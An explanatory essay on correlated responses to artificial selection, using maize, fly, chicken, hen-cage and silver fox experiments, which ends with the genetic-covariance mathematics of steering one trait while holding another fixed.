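Steven and colleagues tried to change G, the matrix of genetic variances and covariances among traits. For four generations they bred from campion families with unusual combinations of flower number and leaf thickness. In one line the genetic correlation between the two traits went from 0.64 to −0.96, and in the other it ended at 0.47, close to the unselected line's 0.52. Each line began with only eight families, so chance probably explains some of the difference.

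Across many species, though, G looks fairly stable. Breeding values for two traits, plotted against each other, form a cloud of points that is often longer in one direction than in others. Arnold, Bürger and colleagues (2008), in *Understanding the Evolution and Stability of the G-Matrix*, reviewed studies that compared these clouds between experimental treatments, sexes, populations and species. For each type of comparison, between 74% and 78% of the results showed some main axes in common. That is a generous standard, since two clouds can share an axis and still differ in size and shape. Small samples also make real differences hard to detect.

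The longest axis of G may also keep its direction while the variation along it shrinks. *Predicting the future* describes an experiment in which Mallard and colleagues let populations of the worm *C. elegans* adapt to high salt for 50 generations, then compared them with revived frozen ancestors. Genetic variance along the longest axis had shrunk, but the axis still pointed the same way. An old estimate of G would still have been a good guide to which traits change together, but a less reliable guide to how much they change.

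In simulations by Jones and colleagues, the orientation of G was most stable in large populations and when mutations tended to affect both traits in a consistent way. Selection along the main axis of G could make the orientation more stable, while selection across that axis made it less stable. A breeder trying to break up a correlation is selecting across the axis, often in a small population, and so has less reason to trust an old estimate.

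Pigliucci (2006), in *Genetic variance–covariance matrices*, argues that the genetic variance–covariance matrix (G) cannot reveal the long-term constraints on evolution at all, because it depends on the population, the environment and the traits that researchers choose to include. Some water plants, for example, grow differently shaped leaves above and below the surface, so a correlation between leaf traits can fail to hold even within one plant. This is a serious objection to treating G as a permanent description of what selection can do, but a much weaker objection to using it to forecast the next generation of the same population, raised in the same conditions.

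## What long breeding experiments changed besides their target

In 1896 C. G. Hopkins of the University of Illinois began selecting maize for the oil and protein in its kernels, and breeders there were still selecting more than a century later. *Maize selection passes the century mark* (2004) calls this the longest continuous genetics experiment in higher plants. No single estimate of G could predict changes that far ahead, but the breeders also kept measuring the trait they were not selecting (protein in the oil lines and oil in the protein lines), so we have a record of how it changed.

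### A century of selection on maize

*From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) describes how Hopkins founded four lines from one variety, Burr's White, one line each for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein. Each generation, the breeders analysed individual ears and kept about one in five for seed, most recently 12 out of 60. After 48 generations, they split off part of each line and began selecting it in the opposite direction, to test whether the line still had useful variation.

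The maize variety Burr's White had about 4.7% oil and 10.9% protein. After a hundred generations of selection, the high-oil line had 22.4% oil and the high-protein line had 26.9% protein, both far outside the range of unselected maize. The low-oil and low-protein lines made no progress after generation 76.

Dudley calls the total response much larger than the variation in an early generation would ordinarily suggest. A likely reason is that many genes affect each trait and the useful variants were rare at the start. Their estimated average frequency in Burr's White was 0.20 for oil and 0.24 for protein. A variant at frequency p contributes 2p(1 − p)a² to the additive variance, which is 0.32a² at p = 0.2 and 0.5a² at p = 0.5. As selection made the useful variants more common, it would therefore have increased the available variation for many generations before using it up.

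The clearest side effect was a loss of starch. Between generations 67 and 99 of the high-protein line, protein rose from 22.8% to 26.9% and starch fell from 32.7% to 23.4%, while oil stayed the same. Between generations 65 and 100 of the high-oil line, oil rose from 16.1% to 22.4%, protein rose by one percentage point and starch fell from 43.5% to 33.6%. Some loss was unavoidable, because a kernel with a larger share of oil or protein must have a smaller share of something else. In the high-oil line, the gains in oil and protein add up to 7.3 points, about three-quarters of the 9.9 points of starch lost. In the high-protein line, protein rose by 4.1 points and starch fell by 9.3, so the gain in protein accounts for less than half of the loss.

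Reversing the direction of selection could undo the effect on starch. After about 20 generations, all four reversed lines had moved significantly in the new direction. In the reversed protein lines, starch rose as protein fell, and vice versa, as a negative genetic correlation predicts.

Over the first 70 generations, protein rose from 10.9% to about 15% in both the high-oil and low-oil lines. A genetic correlation with oil might explain either rise, but it can't easily explain both. Growing conditions may have changed during that time, and the breeders had no seed from the earliest generations to plant beside the later ones for comparison. The lines had also become highly inbred. In the lines selected for protein, oil fell to 3.1% in the low-protein line but did not change in the high-protein line.

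Crosses between the high-oil and low-oil lines mostly show a weak positive correlation between oil and protein, so selection for oil may raise protein a little. A breeder who had only the high-oil line might reasonably have concluded that the effect was much larger, because oil and protein rose together in that line for 70 generations.

### Bristles and fertility in flies

In a shorter experiment, reported in 1949, Kenneth Mather and B. J. Harrison selected fruit flies for more bristles on the abdomen. In about 20 generations the average rose from roughly 36 to 56, but the flies became so infertile that the line was hard to keep going. When Mather and Harrison stopped selecting and let the flies breed freely, the average fell to around 40 within about five generations, and fertility recovered.

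They then selected for more bristles again. The line returned to its earlier peak within a few generations, and this time it stayed fertile. It also kept its high bristle count when they relaxed selection a second time.

Bristle number rose a second time without the infertility returning, which suggests that the same genes did not cause both. Mather and Harrison's explanation was linkage. Variants that added bristles happened to sit near variants that harmed fertility, so selection for more bristles also made the harmful variants more common. During the generations without selection for bristles, sexual reproduction separated some of these variants, and natural selection could then remove the harmful ones without removing all of the bristle variants. This explanation fits the whole sequence well, but the evidence comes from one line, and chance has a large effect in any small population.

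The Illinois maize gives separate evidence that long selection builds up such blocks of neighbouring variants. Dudley and colleagues crossed the high-protein and low-protein lines and tested 64 DNA markers, which are identifiable locations on the chromosomes. In one set of offspring, 38 of the markers were significantly associated with protein, but after four generations of random mating only 13 were. Reshuffling had broken up groups of variants that selection had brought together, though in this case the variants affected the same trait.

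The end of selection alone can't explain a fall from 56 bristles to 40 in five generations, so something must have been pushing the number down. One possibility is a variant that adds bristles when a fly has one copy and kills it when it has two. Yoo (1980) found lethal mutations and others with large effects in fly populations under long selection for a quantitative trait. Artificial selection can keep a lethal variant common because the surviving carriers have the most bristles. When selection stops, a variant with frequency q among the adults falls to q/(1 + q) in the next generation. Starting at 0.4, it drops to 0.29, 0.22, 0.18, 0.15 and 0.13, and the average number of bristles drops too.

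In *Selection for a threshold character in Drosophila*, Latter (1966) examined the same tendency to revert, calling it "homeostatic behaviour", using bristles on the scutellum, a small plate at the back of the thorax. Females normally have four, and selection had raised the average to six. In either experiment, a breeder who tracked only the increase could not have told how much of the gain depended on continued selection.

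### Fast-growing chickens

In 1965, a Dutch broiler, a chicken raised for meat, took 59 days to reach 1.25 kg. In 1996, one took 44 days to reach 1.9 kg. *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (Rauw, Kanis and colleagues, 1998) gives these figures in a review of more than 100 publications on chickens, turkeys, pigs and dairy cattle. Growth has continued to speed up since. According to *Avian Physiology*, commercial birds from 2005 gained 99.6 g a day in their sixth week of life, while birds from a control line gained 20.6 g.

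Feed and housing improved over the same decades, so researchers have to separate their effects from those of breeding. One method is to preserve an old population by mating its members at random, then raise its descendants alongside modern birds. *Effect of Cyclic Heat Stress on Hypothalamic Oxygen Homeostasis and Inflammatory State* describes random-bred broiler lines founded in 1956, 1995 and 2015 that the University of Arkansas keeps. In the comparison that Rauw and colleagues cite, Havenstein and colleagues attributed 85–90% of the increase in broiler weight to genetic selection.

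The commercial birds in that comparison were also much less healthy. By 42 days of age, 9.7% of the commercial birds from 1991 had died, compared with 2.2% of a random-bred line from 1957. After the third week, most deaths in the commercial birds involved sudden collapse, leg problems or ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen. Tibial dyschondroplasia, in which cartilage near the top of the shin bone fails to turn into bone, affected 47.5% of the commercial birds and 1.2% of the older line. The two lines came from different original populations, so some of these differences may not result from selection for growth.

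Experiments that split one population and select in opposite directions are more convincing. In White Rock chickens bred for high or low weight at eight weeks, 17.1% of the heavy line's eggs were defective (double-yolked or missing shells, for instance), compared with 2.4% of the light line's. Chromosomal abnormalities were also more common in the heavy line's embryos (14.5% compared with 6.2%).

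Experiments on these lines also showed how selection had produced the extra weight. Researchers damaged part of the hypothalamus, a brain region that helps control appetite. The light birds became obese, as expected, but the heavy birds did not, apparently because the mechanism that stops a bird from eating was already impaired. When researchers force-fed day-old chicks, light-line chicks could take 150% more than they ate by choice, but heavy-line chicks could take no more. Selection had increased weight largely by producing birds that ate until their guts were full.

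Roberts, in *Side effects of selection in laboratory animals*, offers a similar explanation for why mice bred for early growth tend to get fat as they age. Fast growth requires a large appetite, which does not shrink to match when the growth of lean tissue slows.

How breeders define the target can greatly affect how much harm selection does. Among male chickens, 28% had severe dyschondroplasia in a line selected for weight at six weeks, compared with 3% in a line selected for low feed conversion, meaning little feed per kilogram of growth. Mortality was 7.4% in the first line and 2.0% in the second. Both targets make commercial sense, and either could loosely be called "better growth".

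The evidence from larger animals is more mixed. In one experiment, 41.5% of boars selected for fast lean growth had weak rear legs, compared with 28.1% of unselected boars. Another experiment, which selected for growth alone, found no significant effect on front leg soundness in its fifth generation. Dairy cows with high milk yields often have poorer fertility, though not every study finds this. Rauw and colleagues point out that chicken breeders had selected intensely for body weight and almost nothing else over many short generations, while pig and cattle breeders had selected less intensely and for more traits. They also note that selection experiments on large animals are rare because they are slow and expensive, so most of the evidence comes from farm records, which also reflect each farmer's management.

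A later review, *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production* (van Marle-Köster and Visser, 2021), still found that selection for output often harms health and welfare. Breeders have added several of the affected traits to their goals, but it is unclear whether they give those traits enough weight, according to *How much energetic trade‐offs limit selection?* (Douhard et al., 2021). New problems have also appeared, such as abnormalities in the breast meat of fast-growing chickens.

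### Choosing cages instead of hens

Laying hens in shared cages may peck one another, sometimes fatally, and farmers often trim their beaks to limit the injuries. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an attempt to breed hens that could live together. The experiment began in 1982 with White Leghorns, a common laying breed. Muir caged each cock's daughters together and selected or rejected the whole family according to how the group performed.

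Annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. Over the same period, annual output rose from 91 to 237 eggs per hen alive at the start of the year. Most of that increase came from hens living longer. In the second generation, the average hen survived 169 days of the year and laid on 52% of them, or about 88 eggs. By the sixth, average survival was 348 days, which would give 181 eggs at the same laying rate. The rest of the increase came from a rise in the laying rate to 68%.

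Muir also kept unselected hens, one to a cage, and 9.1% of them died in a year. The selected hens, living in groups, therefore survived about as well as hens with no cage-mates to attack them. Muir took this as a sign that trimming the selected hens' beaks would bring no further benefit. But because the unselected hens lived alone, they don't show how an unselected group would have fared from year to year, and the second generation may have had a bad year. The experiment also had no line selected on individual performance, so it doesn't measure how much better group selection did than the usual method. Craig and Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, used a stronger design to study behaviour, keeping selected, unselected and commercial hens in both single and 12-hen cages, all with intact beaks.

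An invented example shows why it could matter so much whether breeders select individual hens or whole cages. Suppose an aggressive hen lays 250 eggs a year when nobody bothers her, but makes each of her 11 cage-mates lay 10 fewer. A peaceful hen lays 230 and doesn't affect the others. In a mixed cage, the aggressive hen has the best record, so a breeder who compares individuals will choose her. But in a cage of 12 aggressive hens, each loses 110 eggs to the others and lays only 140, while hens in a cage of 12 peaceful ones lay 230 each. A breeder who compares cages will therefore choose the peaceful family.

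The same point can be put in terms of genetic covariance. Let D be a hen's inherited effect on her own laying and S her inherited effect on the laying of each cage-mate. With n hens in a cage, the average changes by

ΔD + (n − 1)ΔS

If a breeder selects hens on their individual laying records and cage-mates are unrelated, a hen's own laying capacity (D) changes by ΔD = βV_D, and her effect on each cage-mate's laying (S) changes by ΔS = βC. Here β is the selection gradient, V_D is the additive variance of D, and C is the genetic covariance of D and S. If V_D = 100, C = −10, β = 0.1 and each cage holds n = 12 hens, each hen's own capacity rises by 10 eggs, but her effect on each of the 11 others worsens by 1 egg. The average hen therefore lays 1 egg fewer, even though the breeder selected the best layers.

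When the breeder scores the whole cage, the total includes the hens' effects on each other. Selection then acts on D + (n − 1)S, a hen's effect on her own laying plus her effects on her n − 1 cagemates. It can't favor a hen for laying one more egg if that makes her cagemates lay more than one fewer. Housing relatives together helps further because sisters tend to share the same inherited effects, which makes the differences between cages larger.

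Muir's result differs from the changes in the maize's starch and the broilers' legs because survival was part of what Muir selected on, both directly and through egg production. Its improvement was therefore not a correlated response in a trait that nobody scored. Group selection can bring a side trait into the target without requiring breeders to measure it in each animal, so Muir did not have to record which hens pecked which. But the method only helps with effects that change the group's total, so it would miss a painful condition that didn't reduce laying or survival.

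Modern breeding companies use both kinds of information. WATTAgNet's *Genomic selection programs prepare today's layers for varied environments* reports that they place groups of half-sisters on different farms and in different types of housing, partly because only some families perform similarly everywhere. *Efficiency of genomic selection in an established commercial layer breeding program* reports that, in one commercial programme, the genetic gain for the third measure of laying was 0.497 in single cages but only 0.199 in group cages. A company that tested hens only in single cages would have overestimated its progress for farmers who keep them in groups.

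### Shared genes, limited resources and inbreeding

When a selected line becomes unhealthy, the cause may be inbreeding, or competition within the body for energy and other resources, rather than the genes that selection favoured.

Inbreeding is the easiest of these to test. Most animals carry some harmful variants that do little damage as long as the other copy of the gene works. Parents who are related are more likely to pass on the same harmful variant, leaving the offspring with no working copy. The inbreeding coefficient, F, is the probability that an individual's two copies of a gene come from the same ancestral copy. In a closed population with a constant effective number of parents, N, it rises over t generations as

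F = 1 − (1 − 1/(2N))^t

By generation 70, the inbreeding coefficient (F) was above 0.8 in all the Illinois maize lines. A population with 22 parents in each generation would reach 0.8 in that time, while one with 500 would reach only about 0.07.

Inbreeding should cause similar problems whether breeders select upwards, downwards or not at all, provided the populations are equally small. These problems also fade quickly if breeders cross the line with an unrelated one. *Effects of inbreeding and artificial selection on reproductive fitness* describes a fly experiment based on this reasoning, in which researchers selected on three different traits and kept control populations to measure the effect of inbreeding independently of selection. Selected animals are often related to one another, which makes a selected line more inbred than an unselected line with the same number of parents, so the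 controls need to be designed carefully.

Large populations offer another test. Weber (1996) selected large populations of flies for flight in a wind tunnel and reported a large genetic change at a small cost in fitness. So strong selection does not always wreck an animal's health, and part of the damage in smaller experiments may come from their size. (Flight is a different trait from bristle number, so the comparison is suggestive at best.)

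Inbreeding can't explain why starch changed direction in the reversed maize lines, since those lines kept getting more inbred. It is also a poor explanation for the loss of fertility in Mather and Harrison's flies, which recovered without any new flies from outside, although natural selection may have removed some of the harmful variants that inbreeding had exposed. It could still explain the odd rise in protein in both oil lines.

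The second explanation, competition for resources, has been popular among animal scientists since Rauw and colleagues proposed it as a general account of side effects. An animal has limited energy, and the energy it uses for growth or milk isn't available for fighting infection or repairing tissue. Wild animals have evolved a workable balance between these uses. Breeders who select only for production shift that balance, and the traits they leave out of the breeding goal are likely to decline first.

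But a faster-growing animal may also eat more. Suppose an animal takes in 100 units of energy and spends 40 on growth and 60 on everything else. Selection could raise growth to 60 by cutting the rest to 40, or by raising intake to 120 and keeping the rest at 60. Only the first change creates a trade-off in energy. Farm animals usually have plenty of food, so the second seems quite possible.

Douhard and colleagues looked for the trade-off in published studies of livestock and laboratory animals. If the theory is right, highly productive breeds should spend a smaller share of their energy on maintaining their bodies. The studies gave little support for this. Selection for feed efficiency, a more direct test, usually reduced the energy spent on maintenance, but the animals did not survive or reproduce any worse later. This substantially weakens resource competition as a general explanation,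 though it may still hold in particular cases. *Reproductive robustness differs between generalist and specialist maternal rabbit lines* found that 20 generations of selection for litter size led female rabbits to put a larger share of their resources into their litters, without increasing how much they could take in. Among Soay sheep on Scottish islands, young males that breed survive less well only in years when the population is dense and food is presumably short.

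Factors other than energy can also limit production. A hen under normal lighting can't lay more than one egg a day, however much she eats. Broilers selected for fast growth have smaller hearts and lungs for their size, and Rauw and colleagues describe evidence that they develop ascites when growing tissue needs more oxygen than the bird can supply. Extra feed wouldn't help with that and might make it worse.

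If shared genes are responsible, selecting the target trait up and down should move the side trait in opposite directions, and the link should persist under good feeding and in a large breeding population. Starch responded this way in maize lines selected for high and low protein. A link that also persists through many generations of random mating is evidence of pleiotropy, in which the same gene affects both traits. In Mather and Harrison's flies, however, the link between bristles and infertility disappeared within a few generations of random mating.

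Even a well-motivated prediction about shared genes can fail. Many biologists expect genes that increase early reproduction to shorten lifespan. *Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes* (Teotónio, Estes and colleagues, 2017) reviews experiments that tested this by selecting worms for early reproduction. The worms' lives did not get shorter, and sometimes got longer, probably because the populations were also adapting to the laboratory.

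Shared genes and limited resources can both contribute to the same correlated effect, since a gene that diverts energy from the immune system to muscle affects both traits. Researchers can test whether energy is the limiting factor by feeding the animals more and seeing whether the harm shrinks. Experience with broiler breeding stock suggests that it often would not. Hens that get too heavy become less fertile, so farmers routinely restrict their growth to keep them reproducing.

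## When an accompanying change is not a correlated response

A trait can change during selection for another trait without that selection causing the change. This may have happened with protein in the Illinois maize lines bred for oil. The same may be true of the best-known experiment on animal domestication, in which Russian geneticists bred foxes for tameness and also got floppy ears, curled tails and white patches.

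### Belyaev's foxes

Darwin noticed that domesticated mammals of different species tend to share features rare in their wild relatives, such as floppy ears, curled tails, patchy coats and longer breeding seasons. Biologists now call these features the domestication syndrome. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev suspected that they all followed from tameness. People kept horses, cattle and dogs for different purposes, but always needed animals that would tolerate them. Fear and aggression depend on hormones and brain chemistry that also help regulate an embryo's development, so breeding for tameness might change many other traits.

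Belyaev began testing this in Novosibirsk in 1959 with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes (a dark form of the red fox), most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes the method. Researchers offered each pup food by hand every month while trying to stroke it, and gave it a final score for tameness at seven or eight months. In later years, they bred no more than about 5% of males and 20% of females. They didn't train the foxes and kept their contact with people short, so that any gain in tameness would be genetic.

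Tameness increased quickly under selection. By the sixth generation the researchers had to add a new top class of tameness for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked people's hands. This class made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth and 70–80% of the population by 1999. After 12 generations, the foxes' blood levels of stress hormones were slightly over half those of a control group, and by about the thirtieth generation they had halved again.

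In the silver fox experiment, white patches began to appear in the eighth to tenth generations, followed by floppy ears and curled tails. Shorter legs and misaligned jaws came after 15 to 20 generations. Dugatkin (2018), in *The silver fox domestication experiment*, gives the strongest version of the story, in which the experiment began with "what amounted to a population of wild foxes" and selection on tameness alone produced the syndrome. Trut is more careful, reporting that the founders were already tamer than wild foxes and that most of the new traits were still rare, with frequencies from a few foxes per 100 to a few per 10,000.

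### The Canadian founders

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced the experiment's foxes to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada. Fur traders had long failed to breed foxes in captivity, because most would not mate and the females often ate their young. In 1887 two islanders started a farm with two breeding pairs. They and later farmers bred for coat colour, including white markings, and their foxes were unusually friendly. In 1928 a promoter of the trade supplied 65 pairs to start fox farming in Russia. Researchers later tested 24 of the experiment's foxes and found Canadian ancestry in the mitochondrial DNA of all of them, which foxes inherit from their mothers.

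Belyaev's foxes came from North America, where Canadian farmers had already seen several of the same novelties: white patches, occasional floppy ears and long breeding seasons. This is a problem for Trut's argument against the idea that strong selection on any complex trait simply brings out whatever unusual variants a population happens to carry. If that were so, Trut reasoned, foxes from "say, North America" would have produced a completely different set of novelties.

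A trait doesn't have to be new to show a correlated response, because selection works mostly on variation that is already present. A floppy-eared fox in Canada shows only that floppy ears did not first arise in Belyaev's experiment. Selection for tameness could still have made them more common.

### Onset, frequency and association

Lord and colleagues proposed three criteria for deciding whether a trait belongs to the domestication syndrome:

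- **Onset:** the trait appears, or at least becomes much more common, when selection for tameness begins.
- **Frequency:** it is significantly more common in the selected population than in the unselected one.
- **Association:** within the selected population, tamer individuals are more likely to have it.

They then collected what researchers had reported about the foxes.

| Trait | Where first reported | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes |
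|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | Canadian farms | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | Unclear | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | Canadian farms | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears slow to stand up | Canadian farms | 0.23% | 0.17% |

Floppy ears, probably the most famous of these traits, have the weakest support. The difference is six foxes in 10,000, and the figures count any pup whose ears still drooped after three weeks, even if they later stood up. The differences in white patches and curled tails are much larger, although the original reports gave no test of statistical significance. The curled tails may not be a separate trait, because foxes raise their tails when excited and a tame fox may do so because it is pleased to see people.

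Lord and colleagues found no data on whether any of the four traits was associated with tameness. For example, nobody had reported whether foxes with white patches were tamer than other foxes in the same population.

The changes in reproduction look more like a correlated response. The selected foxes matured about a month earlier, and 16% had a longer breeding season, though no pups from out-of-season matings survived. An early report from the experiment also found that less fearful foxes bred earlier, and that a fox that grew more fearful with age stopped breeding early. Lord and colleagues suggest that calm foxes breed more easily because stress suppresses reproduction, so they don't count this as a separate part of the syndrome. If they are right, easier breeding would still be a correlated response to selection for calmness, but it wouldn't be a reason to expect white fur.

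Testing for association within the tame population is also difficult because tameness varies little once 70–80% of the foxes are in the top class. A better method is to cross tame animals with aggressive or unselected ones and study the grandchildren, in which the two sets of genes have partly separated. Researchers have done this with rats from another of Belyaev's breeding experiments and found that white spotting was not associated with tameness. Mapping studies of the foxes had not addressed the question.

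Even in the grandchildren of a cross, traits can be associated without depending on the same genes. *The neural crest cell hypothesis* (Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright, 2021) describes crosses between wild and domestic chickens in which several domestication traits at first seemed to come from the same places in the genome. After more generations of interbreeding, the traits turned out to depend on separate genes close together.

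### Founder effects and drift

Genetic variants also become more or less common by luck, because only some animals breed and each passes on a random half of its genes. Geneticists call this genetic drift, and it is strongest in small populations. A founder effect is a sudden form of drift that occurs when the few animals that start a new population happen not to be typical of the old one. The foxes went through at least three founder events: on Prince Edward Island, on export to Russia, and when Belyaev chose his 130 foxes. Lord and colleagues argue that chance alone could therefore explain even large genetic differences between the selected and unselected foxes.

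Trut had rejected a related explanation, that inbreeding had exposed hidden recessive variants. By bringing in foxes from other farms, the researchers had kept the inbreeding coefficient, F, between 0.02 and 0.07, and some of the new traits were not recessive anyway. This is a good answer to the point about inbreeding but not to the one about drift. If many separate lines start with a variant at frequency p, the variance in its frequency among them is roughly

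p(1 − p)F

For p = 0.1 and F = 0.07, this is 0.0063, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.08. Lines that all started at 10% would often end up several percentage points apart, with no selection on the trait at all. (The formula is only a rough guide here, because outside foxes kept entering the population.)

Drift is a possible but not especially likely explanation for white patches appearing in 12% of one fox population and 1% of the other. Trut reports that a single copy of a variant called Star is enough to affect the coat. If Star causes all the patches, its frequency is about 6.2% in the first population and 0.5% in the second. Drift doesn't change the average frequency across many lines, so if they all started at 0.5%, at most about one in 12 could reach 6.2% by drift. Drift becomes more plausible if Belyaev's founders carried Star more often than today's unselected foxes do,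 or if researchers were watching many traits and reported the ones that rose.

The researchers may also have selected for white patches unconsciously. Belyaev was looking for the traits on Darwin's list, and white patches are easy to see. A researcher who expected patched foxes to be tamer might have scored their tameness a little more generously.

Counting more foxes wouldn't settle this, because even a very precise figure from 10,000 foxes would describe a single outcome of drift. Replicate lines, which breeders start from the same stock and select in the same way but never interbreed, are much more informative. If white patches became more common in all five tame lines, drift would be a poor explanation. A rare neutral variant is more likely to decline than to spread, so the chance of five rises under drift alone would be below 1 in 32.

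Replicate lines from the same founders could all show a correlated response that is peculiar to those founders. Suppose the tamest founders happened to carry Star close to a variant that reduces fear. Selection would then spread both variants in every line. This would be a real correlated response, but it would come from an accident in the founding stock and could fade, as the link between bristles and infertility did in Mather and Harrison's flies. Johnsson and colleagues raise this possibility for the foxes and point out that such effects are likely to be larger in small populations. Testing a claim about foxes in general would require lines from several unrelated stocks.

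### Choosing the control

How different the tame foxes' skulls look depends on which foxes they are compared with. Trut reported that the tame foxes had shorter, wider snouts and smaller skull heights and widths than other farmed foxes. Kistner, Zink and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, measured 30 skulls from the tame population, 23 from the unselected one and 20 from wild foxes, nearly all trapped in eastern Canada between 1894 and 1952. On a standard measure of difference in overall shape, the tame and unselected foxes were 0.015 apart, while the wild foxes were 0.039 from the tame ones and 0.035 from the unselected ones.

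Relative to skull size, both farmed groups had brain cavities about 7% smaller and snouts about 2% shorter than those of the wild foxes. The two farmed groups did not differ significantly in any of the seven individual measurements. Most of the difference from wild foxes was therefore already present in farmed foxes that Belyaev's team had not selected. Someone who compared only the tame foxes with wild ones might well have attributed the smaller brain and shorter face, both part of the syndrome, to his selection.

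Kistner and colleagues can't say what caused the change. Fur farmers may have selected for calmness without meaning to, since calm foxes breed better in cages. Founder effects are another possible cause. Perhaps a lifetime of farm food is too, in which case the change would not be genetic. Their samples were small, so they could have missed slight differences between the farmed groups.

Belyaev's team also bred a line of foxes for aggression. If selection for tameness produces white patches and floppy ears, selection for aggression should make them rarer. Gleeson and Wilson (2023), in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, note that domestication traits also occur in the aggressive line, and take this as a sign that something else about captivity contributes. The presence of these traits is fairly weak evidence on its own, though,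 because the prediction is only that they should be rarer.

Gleeson and Wilson's other example is an older experiment in which Helen King and Henry Donaldson kept wild-caught rats in captivity for 25 generations without trying to tame them. Only six of the first 20 wild females bred. Later generations were fertile and had lost their fear of people, and some had piebald coats or stubby tails. Although nobody chose the rats for tameness, it may still have mattered, because the calmest rats were probably the ones that managed to raise young.

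### The defence and the neural crest

Several researchers replied to Lord and colleagues. According to Gleeson and Wilson, Zeder (2020) argued in *Straw Foxes* that finding the syndrome in the founding foxes can hardly show that it doesn't exist. That seems right, because the Canadian foxes were already adapting to life with people. But it doesn't support the claim that Belyaev's selection produced the traits, and a simpler explanation for the white markings is that Canadian farmers liked them and bred for them.

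Wright, Henriksen and Johnsson objected in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020) that the three criteria are too strict and exclude changes that nearly all domestic animals share. They defended a smaller syndrome but saw little evidence that pleiotropy causes it. Lord, Larson and Karlsson replied in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that only tameness is clearly universal, and that it is universal because people define domestication by it. They added that researchers have rarely, if ever, worked out how much two populations would differ without domestication.

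Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch proposed the best-known genetic explanation in 2014. Neural crest cells form early in an embryo, along what will become the spinal cord, then migrate to many parts of the body. They give rise to pigment cells, much of the face and part of the adrenal glands, which release stress hormones. Selection for tameness might favour genetic variants that reduce the number of these cells or slow their migration. Animals with these variants would have a weaker stress response, and might also have unpigmented patches and a differently shaped face.

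Star, a coat-colour variant in the foxes, delays the migration of pigment-cell precursors by about two days, which may kill some of them and leave white patches. But *The taming of the neural crest* points out that no genetic evidence was known to link this delay to tameness. Without that evidence, Star could just have happened to be common in the tame line.

Later genetic work has mostly examined tameness itself. Dugatkin describes two studies from 2018. One identified a region of chromosome 15 associated with domestication, including a gene that affects how connections between nerve cells change. The other found more than 100 genes whose activity in the front of the brain differed between tame and aggressive foxes. The second study also cited support for the neural crest hypothesis, but Johnsson and colleagues found that this support consisted of a few genes, such as *Wnt3* and *Wnt4*,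 from families with many other roles. Wnt signals help to build nearly every part of the body, so selection on the brain could have changed the same genes.

The dispute is still open. *The domestication of the larynx* treats the fox and rat experiments as strong support for correlated changes. Gleeson and Wilson accept a loose domestication syndrome but attribute it to changes in reproduction, such as less fighting between males and a steadier food supply, rather than to shared genes. Few doubt that the foxes became tamer for genetic reasons, and the fall in stress hormones is a plausible correlated response. The evidence doesn't yet show whether the changes in the ears and coat are also correlated responses or have some other explanation.

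A change that accompanies selection is good evidence of shared structure only if it recurs in replicate lines, exceeds the change in unselected controls kept in the same conditions, and correlates with the target trait across individuals. Much the same applies to a fine-tuned AI model, whose behaviour may shift because of a quirk in the training data. An experiment with replicate lines and controls would be slow and expensive in foxes. They breed once a year, so ten generations take a decade, and in the late 1990s Trut's group could not afford to feed its existing herd and cut it from 700 breeding animals to 100. Replicate lines of flies or mice are far cheaper to keep.

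## What steering requires beyond moving one trait

A breeder who has run the replicate lines and controls that the fox experiment lacked, and is confident that a side trait changes with the target, still doesn't know whether they could have changed the target without changing the side trait. To find out, they would have to select on both traits at once. The equation R = Gβ predicts the result.

In the earlier two-trait example, with variances of 4 for the target and 9 for the side trait and a genetic correlation of 0.5, a selection gradient of 0.5 on the target alone raised the target by 2 and the side trait by 1.5. The genetic covariance was 3, so to hold the side trait still, the breeder needs a second gradient, β₂, that satisfies

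3 × 0.5 + 9β₂ = 0

so β₂ = −1/6. This counter-push also reaches the target through the covariance, and the target now rises by only

4 × 0.5 + 3 × (−1/6) = 1.5

The breeder has lost a quarter of the gain, which is the square of the genetic correlation. The same rule holds for any two traits, as long as the push on the target stays the same. A correlation of 0.3 reduces the response by 9%, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it by 81%.

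### A definition of steering ability

Steering ability is the power to move a target trait while putting the side traits at chosen values. Let d be the list of changes the breeder wants, one for each trait. They need gradients for which Gβ = d. If every combination of the traits has some additive genetic variance, G has an inverse, and the answer is

β = G⁻¹d

Here are the gradients that four different wishes would require in the example.

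| Wanted change in target | Wanted change in side trait | Gradient on target | Gradient on side trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +1.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| +2 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.22 |
| +2 | −1 | 0.78 | −0.37 |
| +2 | −2 | 0.89 | −0.52 |

All four are possible, but each row requires stronger selection than the one above it. Breeders can only select so strongly, because they need enough parents to keep the population going, so their ability to steer is partly a matter of degree. It fails completely only where some combination of traits has no additive variance.

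The target's responsiveness depends on only one number in G, its own variance of 4. In three populations with genetic correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1, a gradient of 0.5 on the target would raise it by 2. The breeder could hold the side trait constant without losing any of this gain in the first population, but would lose a quarter of it in the second. In the third, holding the side trait constant would be impossible because it would always rise by 3 when the target rose by 2. Someone who recorded only the target's response could not tell the three populations apart, however many times they repeated the experiment.

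Hansen and Houle (2008), in *Measuring and comparing evolvability and constraint in multivariate characters*, worked out measures that do tell them apart. Apply a gradient of 1 to the target in the original example, and the target rises by 4 while the side trait rises by 3. Evolvability is the response in the direction of selection, which is 4. Conditional evolvability is the response in that direction when nothing else may change, which is 3. Dividing the second by the first gives the autonomy, 0.75, or the share of the target's genetic variation that is independent of the side trait. For a gradient of length 1 in any direction, the formulas are

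evolvability = βᵀGβ

conditional evolvability = 1 / (βᵀG⁻¹β)

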